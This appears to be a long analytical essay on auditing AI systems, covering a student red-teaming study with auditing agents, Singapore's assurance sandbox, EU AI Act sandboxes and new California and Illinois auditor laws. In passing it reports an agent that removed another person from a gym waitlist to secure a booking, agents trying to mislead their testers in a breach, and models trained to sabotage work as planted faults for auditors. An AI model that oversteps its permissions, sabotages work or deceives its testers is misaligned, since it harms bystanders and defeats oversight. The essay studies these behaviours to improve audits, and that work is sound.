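| Decide which findings matter | None | Does all of it |

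The auditors were 71 students on one university course, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each had 12 minutes with the agents and 12 without, and about half used the agents first. The average success rate of their attacks was 14.2% with the agents, compared with 4.0% without them. They also made more attempts with the agents, 310 compared with 248. Individual students tried a wider range of attacks with the agents, but as a group they covered every type on the researchers' list even without them.

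The success rate depends on the students' own verdicts. With the agents, they could see an AI opinion when they decided, so they may have attacked better, noticed more failures or become quicker to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

The failure-detection agent flagged 275 of the 310 attempts. Students kept its label for the type of failure in 264 of those cases, yet only 51 attempts counted as successful attacks. The agent probably flagged too much, as some students complained. Students could edit the AI-drafted reports, but they submitted 150 of the 160 unchanged. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the AI-assisted reports.

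In the bank study, Park and colleagues compared unaided students with students who had the full set of agents, but didn't test an equivalent of the scripted workflow, so some of the gain may not have needed an agent. The agent that suggested attacks worked from a table of 12 strategies, with an example of each, which the researchers could have given the students on paper. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the students also had the agents, compared with 4.4% when they didn't. This fits the idea that seeing good examples helps, but more lenient verdicts would produce the same pattern.

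### What practitioners kept for themselves

Park and colleagues then asked four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail to try the tool and look through the students' audits, and interviewed them afterward. Because there were so few interviews, the answers are best read as a list of requirements to consider.

They were willing to let agents produce variations on an attack and sort the results. One would add the generated attacks to her team's existing test set after people had chosen the areas of concern. People still decided what mattered, partly because they disagreed about it. One would escalate privacy and fairness failures however rare they were, while another looked first at severity. A third started with the most common failure and asked whether the model or a missing filter had caused it.

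They also wanted evidence about the auditing agents. To judge coverage, they needed to know how often the agents had tested each kind of behaviour and how often it failed. One worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages", so that a large set would contain many near-copies. They wanted to control the variety of attacks and see when someone had last updated the agent's strategies. Another concern was whether the agent that flags failures was reliable. One practitioner said of the change in their work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

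### When the auditing agent changes

After fixing a fault, a practitioner will want to repeat the attack to check the fix. The result is hard to interpret if the auditing agent has changed in the meantime. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the versions of the target and every agent, keeping the full sequence of each attack, and periodically testing the agents themselves.

Suppose an auditing agent flags 60 of 200 conversations with a shopping assistant in March. By June, the developer has repaired the assistant, a supplier has updated the model behind the auditing agent, and the agent flags only 30 of 200 new conversations. If the team kept the March conversations, it can run the updated agent on them. If the agent flags about 60 again, the repair probably worked. If it flags about 30, the drop came from the update to the agent, and people would have to label some of the conversations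 to find out whether the agent had become more accurate or more lenient.

To find out whether the agent that invents attacks has become weaker, the team would have to try old and new attacks on the same version of the assistant, several times each, since neither model gives the same answer every time. Rereading old conversations can't show this, because a weaker agent would have held different conversations.

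Ahmadi Achachlouei also ties evidence to versions. Each record carries a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered it, and the scripts stay fixed within a round of testing. Running the same script twice gives the same result, but the study hasn't tested whether an agent would also be consistent. A planned trial would give one fixed version of one model 24 cases, built from 12 independent scenarios.

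Such a trial could show whether the method is practical, but not that the agent is safe. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true failure rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 12 cases that is 22%, and reaching 1% takes 299 cases. If two validators each spent half an hour per case, the longest typical time the planned trial allows, 299 cases would take 299 hours and cost about $45,000. The agent's runs would cost at most $1,500, so the validators' time would be the main expense, as people's time is in a Petri audit. In the earlier example with 20 validations, a single retest on this scale would raise the saving needed per validation from 34 hours to 49.

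A bank may not get to choose when to retest an AI agent. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough, because a new model, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that suppliers may change the model inside a product while the bank's contract stays the same. A bank would want the contract to require notice of such changes, and a way to work without the agent until the bank has retested it.

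The scripted workflow gives the bank that option because it runs with or without an agent. A red team can build something similar by saving every successful attack and using ordinary software to resend them all after each change to the target. The team then doesn't need an agent to rediscover known faults, though someone still has to judge the new replies, and longer attacks may need adjusting when the target answers differently.

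## Sandboxes run by public bodies in Singapore and the European Union

A large bank has validators who can decide how far to trust an auditing agent, but a hospital or a small software firm may have nobody whose job is to test AI. Public bodies in Singapore and the European Union help such organisations through programmes they call sandboxes. Singapore's programme pairs them with specialist testers, while the EU's puts them under a regulator's supervision. Neither programme has to isolate the AI system from the real world, and 16 of the 17 AI applications in Singapore's first round were already in use.

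### How Singapore pairs firms with testers

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government regulator, ran that first round, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, from February to May 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations worked with 16 testing firms. Some already had a partner, and the foundation matched the others.

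The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. The tester also had to test the whole application, because a sound model can still give wrong answers when a firm connects it to the wrong records. Testers used four methods and often combined them.

| Method | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users and unusual situations | 10 | Guardrails AI invents types of traveller for Changi Airport's chatbot, and a model writes their questions |
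| Data made for one application | 9 | Verify AI has a model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Red-teaming | 7 | Vulcan tries to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal trade secrets |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX runs general content-safety tests on a health chatbot |

Most testers ran a few hundred cases, but two ran tens or hundreds of thousands, a scale that depends on automated scoring. One of the two, PRISM Eval, used an automated tool to attack the airport's chatbot over several turns, much as Petri's auditor model does.

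People still did much of the work. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of staff time, or $7,500 to $15,000 at the rate of $150 an hour used earlier, while running the models seems to have cost little. Staff spent much of their time deciding what to test. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see the results. This probably made firms more willing to join. It also meant that the regulator learned how firms test their applications, but not how well the applications performed or whether the tests missed faults that appeared later.

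### Testing a hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' medical reports and recommend follow-up checks based on medical guidelines. Softserve, which tested the model, could use the hospital's past records, but people had to add some new annotations to the records before automated tests could use them.

A judge model can score how closely the application's final output matches a version that a medical expert considers correct. But a standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report that gets nine of ten facts right would then score 90%, even if its one mistake is the number of polyps, which could make the summary useless.

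Softserve added two tests of the intermediate steps. The first compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list. The second ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed set of rules, to see what the application should have recommended.

Suppose a patient had four polyps, and the guideline calls for an earlier check-up after four than after two. If the application records two and recommends the later date, the first test catches the wrong number and the second shows that the recommendation followed correctly from it, so the developers know to repair the extraction step. If the application records two but recommends the earlier date, the recommendation is right only by luck, and a test of the recommendation alone would miss the error.

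The extra tests used ordinary scripts instead of a judge model, as the bank's scripted workflow did. A language model still extracted facts for the evaluation. The expert's list was the independent standard, and the pilot's main report doesn't show how often the application departed from it.

### What participants learned about judge models

Testers used judge models to help evaluate 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the counts in the AI Verify Foundation's table and text differ), and about as many projects used human reviewers. Most testers who used a judge model calibrated it by comparing its verdicts with those of experts and adjusting its instructions.

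Calibration can expose a disagreement about what the judge should measure. A "faithful" answer might be one that the source document supports, or one that the document doesn't contradict. If a road safety chatbot invents a fine that its document never mentions, the answer fails by the first definition and passes by the second. A judge that applies one definition perfectly is still measuring the wrong thing if the testers meant the other.

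Shahul E.S., co-founder of the testing firm Ragas, recommends asking experts for the reason behind each verdict, because the reasons can help train the judge. A tester who does this needs to measure the judge's accuracy on a fresh set of expert verdicts, because the judge may simply have learned the examples used to correct it.

PwC's Leigh Bates warned that a judge model may favour an application built on the same family of models, though PwC hadn't seen this in its own work. The foundation concluded that judge models are needed because people can't read everything, but that experts must still be involved at every stage. It added that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

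### The guidance and the toolkit

IMDA drew on the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). This voluntary guidance covers false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts meant to override an application's safeguards. A firm chooses the risks that matter, sets a pass mark for each, and tests the application against them.

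IMDA lets each firm choose its own pass mark, because a tool that diagnoses illness has to be more accurate than one that answers general customer questions. This is reasonable, but a firm can then pass by choosing a low mark.

The guidance suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. If an application passes all 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, by the same formula that gave 22% for 12 cases in the bank study. That many prompts is enough to catch common faults but may miss rare ones.

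For rare faults, the guidance contains a mistake. It states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, a figure from a guest article by a Guardrails AI co-founder in the pilot's report. If *r* is the failure rate and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, and the judge would still have to recognise the failure. The guidance uses its incorrect figure to argue that brute-force testing may be impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. But a firm that relied on the guidance's figure, ran 10,000 prompts and saw no failures would be far too confident.

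The foundation also maintains Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that is gradually adding the recommended tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how a user connects an application, then selects a risk to test. Moonshot pairs each set of prompts with a suitable way of scoring the replies. One benchmark on harmful content uses Llama Guard 2, a small model from Meta, as the judge. IMDA reports that it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives considered. Users would also want to know its false-positive rate, because a judge can miss fewer unacceptable replies by wrongly flagging more acceptable ones.

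The toolkit's developers chose and checked this judge themselves. Outsiders can repeat the check because the code is open, and users can substitute their own judge. IMDA advises having experts test a smaller sample to confirm that the automated scoring works, but this is optional.

On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second starter kit, for agents. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that was supposed to book a gym class but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. The agent could have passed a test that checked only whether it got the booking.

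### Who checks Singapore's testers

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Regulators of particular industries can also use it to try out their own testing guidelines, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, because the latest group had 13.

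The latest group includes a hiring agent, an accounting application that uses agents, and a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people. Changi General Hospital returned with a different tester and a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. The foundation's overview describes what the testers examined but not how the applications scored.

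Firms looking for a tester have had little way to tell good ones from bad ones. Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks on a client's system. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the pilot's results support him, since standard benchmarks were useful for testing anything specific to the application in only a few projects.

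The foundation now accredits testers. It checks their technical skills against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and reviews their track record, finances and capacity. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026).

All five firms had been testers in the pilot, which is unsurprising in such a small field. But this means the AI Verify Foundation is judging them against guidance that their own work helped to shape. The foundation also wants the testing market to grow, which gives it a reason not to be too strict. The criteria in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* don't include a minimum detection rate. Asking applicants to find planted faults, as AuditBench does, would test their skill more directly than reviewing their track record.

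Accrediting a testing firm doesn't certify the applications it tests. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, and that the client is responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The client therefore doesn't have to act on a bad result unless it has promised its customers that it will.

Different testers might also reach different verdicts. Pilot participants suggested, as one aim for future standards, that two testers should get the same result for the same system. The pilot provided little evidence of whether they do, because 15 of the 17 applications had only one testing firm. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first of its kind. A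 standard could make methods more alike, but to find out whether testers agree, someone would still have to give several of them the same application and compare their findings.

### What a firm gets from an EU sandbox

In the EU, a firm in a sandbox deals with a public authority that can stop the test. A member state can run its own sandbox, run one jointly with other states, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent access. Article 58 of the AI Act opens the sandboxes to any company that is developing an AI system and meets published selection criteria. Small firms normally enter free, and those based in the EU get priority.

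A small company developing a tool that ranks job applicants, which the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, might apply to join a sandbox. The authority running it has three months to decide. Once they have agreed on a plan, the authority advises the company on the law and helps it identify risks, such as those to applicants from a particular group. If the authority finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce, it can suspend or end the test.

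If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test. Outside the sandbox, fines for breaching the duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A data protection authority that actively helped supervise the test can't fine the company under data protection law either. But the company remains liable for harm to other people, so someone unlawfully denied a job in a trial with real vacancies can still sue.

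The protection from fines under the AI Act probably matters less than it seems, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A company that tests its tool only on invented applicants would have faced little risk of a fine under the Act even without the protection. Protection under data protection law may matter more, since that law applies whenever a company uses real people's data.

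Market surveillance authorities and independent assessors must take the company's exit report "positively into account", which should speed up the conformity assessment, but they don't have to accept its conclusions. For a hiring tool, the company normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the exit report may be the only record that a public authority looked at the system before its release. The public sees the report only if the company and the authority both agree to publish it.

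Article 59 also allows companies to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. It applies only to systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as public health or transport safety, and only when anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. The company must keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected environment, similar to a technical sandbox. It must also delete the data afterwards and make sure the tests don't affect decisions about the people concerned.

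Article 59 could restrict automated testing because it doesn't allow personal data created in the sandbox to be shared outside it. If a hospital's test produced transcripts about real patients, the hospital probably couldn't send them to a judge model on an outside company's servers. It would need a judge model that runs inside the protected environment, and that model might be less capable.

### How far the national sandboxes have got

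The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted this year, moved the deadline for opening a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Spain started early with a pilot under a royal decree of November 2023, and selected 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. Under the decree, participants assess their own compliance with the requirements. Denmark opened a sandbox in 2024, which at first offered advice on data protection.

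None of the national sandboxes is known to use one AI model to test another. The EU AI Act would allow this, and under Article 58, sandboxes should help develop tools for testing qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But the Act has no rule on who should validate a model that a company uses to judge another in a sandbox. The supervising authority could demand evidence that the judging model works, but it would need staff who know what evidence to ask for.

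### Whether these programmes are worth having

The best argument for a regulatory sandbox is that the regulator learns from real products before it has to enforce the rules. Spain used its pilot to develop guides to the Act's requirements, and firms outside the sandbox can use them too. Singapore moved from a pilot to written guidance in under a year and to accredited testers nine months later. A regulator that waited for complaints would probably have learned more slowly, and only after people had been harmed.

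Small firms stand to gain the most, because a start-up in the sandbox can ask the authority questions about the Act for free, while a large company can already pay lawyers to interpret it. The start-up still has to pay for its own staff's time, which could cost $15,000, excluding repairs, if testing takes as long as it did in Singapore. The state also has to pay its supervisors, which limits how many firms it can admit.

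That limit weakens what anyone can conclude from the results. Even if Spain had chosen the 12 systems in its pilot at random, a clean result for all of them would have proved as little as 12 clean cases in the bank study. Spain chose them from firms that had applied. Those firms may be more careful than average, or they may have applied because they were unsure whether their product was legal. Either way, a regulator that based its rules on them could misjudge the firms that didn't apply.

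Singapore has the same problem with volunteers, and its regulator doesn't see their results, whereas the EU authorities do and so have a better chance of learning which tests work. Seeing the results might also discourage firms with something to hide from taking part, although the protection from fines is meant to reassure them.

Customers may also mistake participation for approval. An employer choosing between two hiring tools could prefer the one that "completed a government sandbox", without knowing that the exit report covers an earlier version of the tool or that the company's own judge model scored the tests. Singapore's foundation puts its disclaimers on the accreditation page, but a tester's client has little reason to repeat them in its advertising.

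An authority could reduce this risk by requiring every exit report to name the version of the system and the models that tested it, and to state how often the judge model agreed with people on a random sample of transcripts. The company would need people to label a few hundred transcripts. At 20 minutes and $50 each, 300 would cost $15,000, about as much as one of the larger typical projects in Singapore. A small firm might not be able to afford that on top of its own testing, so the authority would have to accept a smaller sample or pay for the labels itself.

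## Laws in California and Illinois on who may audit AI

The programmes in Singapore and the EU are voluntary. In 2026, California and Illinois passed three laws on auditing AI, and the one in Illinois makes audits compulsory for the largest developers. The laws cover who may audit AI, who may pay, and what the auditor must report. None of them mentions audits by AI models. California's two laws define an "AI auditor" as a person or organisation that audits AI, so a judge model can't be one.

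| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must hire an auditor every year | Auditors must register | The state can recognise expert auditors |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody, the developer chooses | Nobody, registering is enough | Government Operations Agency |
| Penalty | Fines on the developer | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | Loss of recognition |
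| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require them to hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

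From 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises to test every new model for sabotage with an automated auditing tool and to have a person read the 50 worst transcripts, the auditor has to find out whether the developer did so. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or decide whether 50 transcripts were enough. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer ways to fail the audit, much like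 a firm in Singapore that sets itself a low pass mark. Daniel Kokotajlo called for legal mandates for evaluations of the models themselves, which the Illinois law doesn't require.

The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

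The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can require that the auditor read them on its premises, without copying them or taking notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they would also make automated auditing harder. An auditor with 10,000 transcripts to review couldn't send them to its own judge model. It would have to install a model on the developer's machines or borrow one of the developer's, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did.

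Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more than the fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work.

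The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers would therefore not have to report deception that Petri provokes on purpose. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion, so a similar breach would qualify only if the agents' attempts to mislead their testers fell outside that exception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

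### California's register and its expert auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws in September 2026. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The state doesn't assess the auditor's competence, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

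California's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors can't audit their own work or take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Firms can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months. People can't negotiate for a job with a client while they are working on its audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the law has no waiting period.

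Every audit report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any access the auditor lacked. The auditor must keep the evidence for ten years. For an automated audit, that evidence would probably include the transcripts and scores on which the results are based.

SB 813 adds a higher tier, the *independent verification organisation*, an auditor the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for recognition by 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free of the client's control. It can withdraw recognition for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Recognised auditors must report each year on their methods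 and on changes to their funding that affect their independence. Virginia had already approved a framework for independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

Neither California law requires anyone to undergo an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written in July, noted that the state had not yet required independent AI audits. The register will therefore regulate a market where demand depends on other laws or on customers who want an audit anyway.

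The definition of a covered audit also leaves out much of the testing described so far. It includes only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, whereas a previous draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Under the final wording, a firm that checks whether a developer followed a legally required testing procedure would have to register, but a researcher who runs Petri on a public model to see whether it lies probably wouldn't. This spares academics some paperwork, but California will have the least information about the auditors who rely most on automation.

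### How the laws would apply to an automated audit

An auditor might have to disclose its AI tools even though the laws don't mention them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that applicants for recognition must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, which would naturally include a judge model. In Illinois, the audit report must describe the method. Writing "we used AI-assisted transcript review" might satisfy either requirement, but it wouldn't give enough detail to repeat the audit.

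The laws require little proof that the tools work. Under AB 1405, an auditor must explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. If it advertises that its system finds 90% of hidden faults, it must say where the figure comes from. The source might be a test in which the system found 18 of 20 planted faults, and the true rate could then be as low as 68%. An auditor that makes no such claims has nothing to explain, so the rule mostly burdens auditors that measure and report their error rates.

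People or firms remain responsible for the findings in both states. In Illinois, a lead auditor signs to certify the results, and the report lists everyone involved. In California, the registered auditor, which could be a company, signs a statement that the audit followed the law. Neither state sets a minimum for how much a person must read. A lead auditor could sign after looking at ten transcripts out of a million if this met accepted auditing standards, which don't yet specify how much reading is enough.

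All three laws also define independence through money, jobs and control. A firm with no ties to Anthropic could use Claude models to audit and judge Claude, and its staff would satisfy every specific rule. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work wouldn't apply, because the firm didn't build Claude. None of the specific rules covers the relationship between the auditing model and the model it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander's arithmetic on shared mistakes suggests that this omission is serious, however scrupulous the firm's staff are.

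Illinois comes closest to addressing automated checking, in a minor clause that requires large developers to publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would help software compare what a company promised with what it reported, but the company still writes both documents.

California can fill some of these gaps without a new law. The Government Operations Agency may adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, and it decides what applicants for recognition must submit. It could require the same details about AI tools that would improve EU exit reports, such as how often a judge model agrees with people. Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether developers of the most powerful systems should have embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. As of early October,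 the group was due to report in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### The liability protection that SB 813 lost

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. Legislators replaced its contents with a plan similar to one by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst. Ball proposed that governments license private certifiers, and that developers who meet a certifier's standards receive protection from some lawsuits. This protection would give developers a reason to volunteer, and the state wouldn't have to write technical rules that soon went out of date.

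Under the early drafts, the Attorney General would have approved certifiers for three years at a time. The first of these drafts gave the developer a defence against liability if a certified model injured someone. The next weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the law Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a court can take it into account and still find against the developer.

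So the law didn't keep Ball's exchange. It also left out a proposed state commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that go well beyond it. Each cut removed a possible reason to oppose the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven votes against the bill in the Senate in January and none in the final vote in August.

Removing the protection weakened the incentive to seek an audit, but it was probably the right decision given the evidence from planted faults. AuditBench's investigator found fewer than a quarter of the faults in its hardest group of models. If a certifier with a similar detection rate had approved a model, the certificate would have been a poor reason to deny an injured person compensation. The case for offering protection in exchange for audits would be stronger if certifiers had to publish their detection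 rates and the protection depended on those rates.

Other proposals address how much an audit can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, describes four assurance levels. The lowest resembles current outside testing, with limited time and access, while the highest is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades an audit by its independence and evidence. Either scheme would give readers more information than the word "audited" does. The Illinois law has no such levels, so an auditor who spent a week reading policies and one who spent three months examining records could both report that a developer had substantially complied.

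### When developers pay the auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that the companies will invite them back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

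California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the audit's result. This prevents the most direct financial pressure on auditors, but an auditor paid $1 million a year regardless of its findings can still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. An earlier draft of SB 813 barred recognised auditors from any financial dependence on the companies they assess. The final version drops that phrase and allows payment at market rates, although the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement.

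The usual defence of letting AI companies pay their own auditors is that somebody has to pay, and that companies have long paid accountants to audit their books. California's law relies on this comparison, because it lets licensed accountants meet its rules on independence by following their own profession's rules. However, AI auditors in Illinois won't need a licence, so they won't have one to lose as accountants do.

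Refusing payment helps only partly, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access can be as cautious as one that depends on it for money. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from some free use of their models. But in a report that NPR quotes, it disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for audits, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way. But pooling the money would do little good if each developer still chose its own auditor, because the auditor would still want to be chosen again. The fund or a public body would have to assign the auditors.

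More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full control over what they publish and for companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A lenient auditor would then risk being contradicted by a stricter one. This seems the most useful of these approaches for automated audits, because a second group could rerun the tests with different models and check whether the result holds.

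The consulting firm Accenture's work with Anthropic could be a conflict of interest under California's rule but not under Illinois's. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools, and the companies didn't address the potential conflict in their press releases. California's AB 1405 covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, so this one could be a problem in a covered audit. Illinois bars only a financial interest in the other party, without defining the term, so Accenture might meet its rule.

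### Who should decide whether an auditor is good enough

The argument for giving the state this role is that it can demand access, revoke a bad auditor's licence and operate without relying on developers for business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI regulation modelled on aviation, with qualified outsiders testing the most powerful models and the power to block the release of any that fail. HF4544, a bill in the Minnesota Legislature, would have the state license verification organisations. The weakness is that states move slowly compared with AI development. California has until 2028 to publish its criteria and won't require registration until 2029, while every model in Petri's first comparison had a successor within about a year.

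A standards body can bring together people who know how the tests work, and one standard could serve many states, so auditors wouldn't face a different examination in each. Both California laws defer to recognised standards where they exist, but standards for validating a judge model are still at an early stage. A standard could also become the minimum that organisations settle for. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that they tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement.

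Under Ball's plan, competing private certifiers could adopt new methods within weeks and drop those that fail. Competition works well if customers reward strictness, but the customers here are developers, and if every certificate brings the same legal protection, they will find the easiest one to get the most attractive. The plan depends on a regulator that can recognise a lax certifier and revoke its licence, which requires much of the same expertise as certifying auditors directly.

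On technical grounds, developers have the best case for validating auditors. They can plant faults in an unreleased model and see whether an auditor finds them, as Anthropic did when it trained versions of Claude to sabotage its work. They also hold the real transcripts and know which failures have occurred. But a developer that validates its own auditors can keep the ones that suit it, and outsiders may never hear about the rest.

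The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives developers most of this power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord goes further than Illinois's law in one respect, because the monitoring covers how the systems behave as well as whether the paperwork is in order. But it creates no legal duty, so a company can hire a weak auditor without breaking the law.

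These institutions could share the work. Developers could supply models with planted faults, mixed with sound ones, and a body they don't control could choose which models each auditor receives. That body would then publish how many faults the auditor found and how many sound models the auditor wrongly flagged. California's agency could make such a test part of the application for recognition, although SB 813 doesn't require it to.
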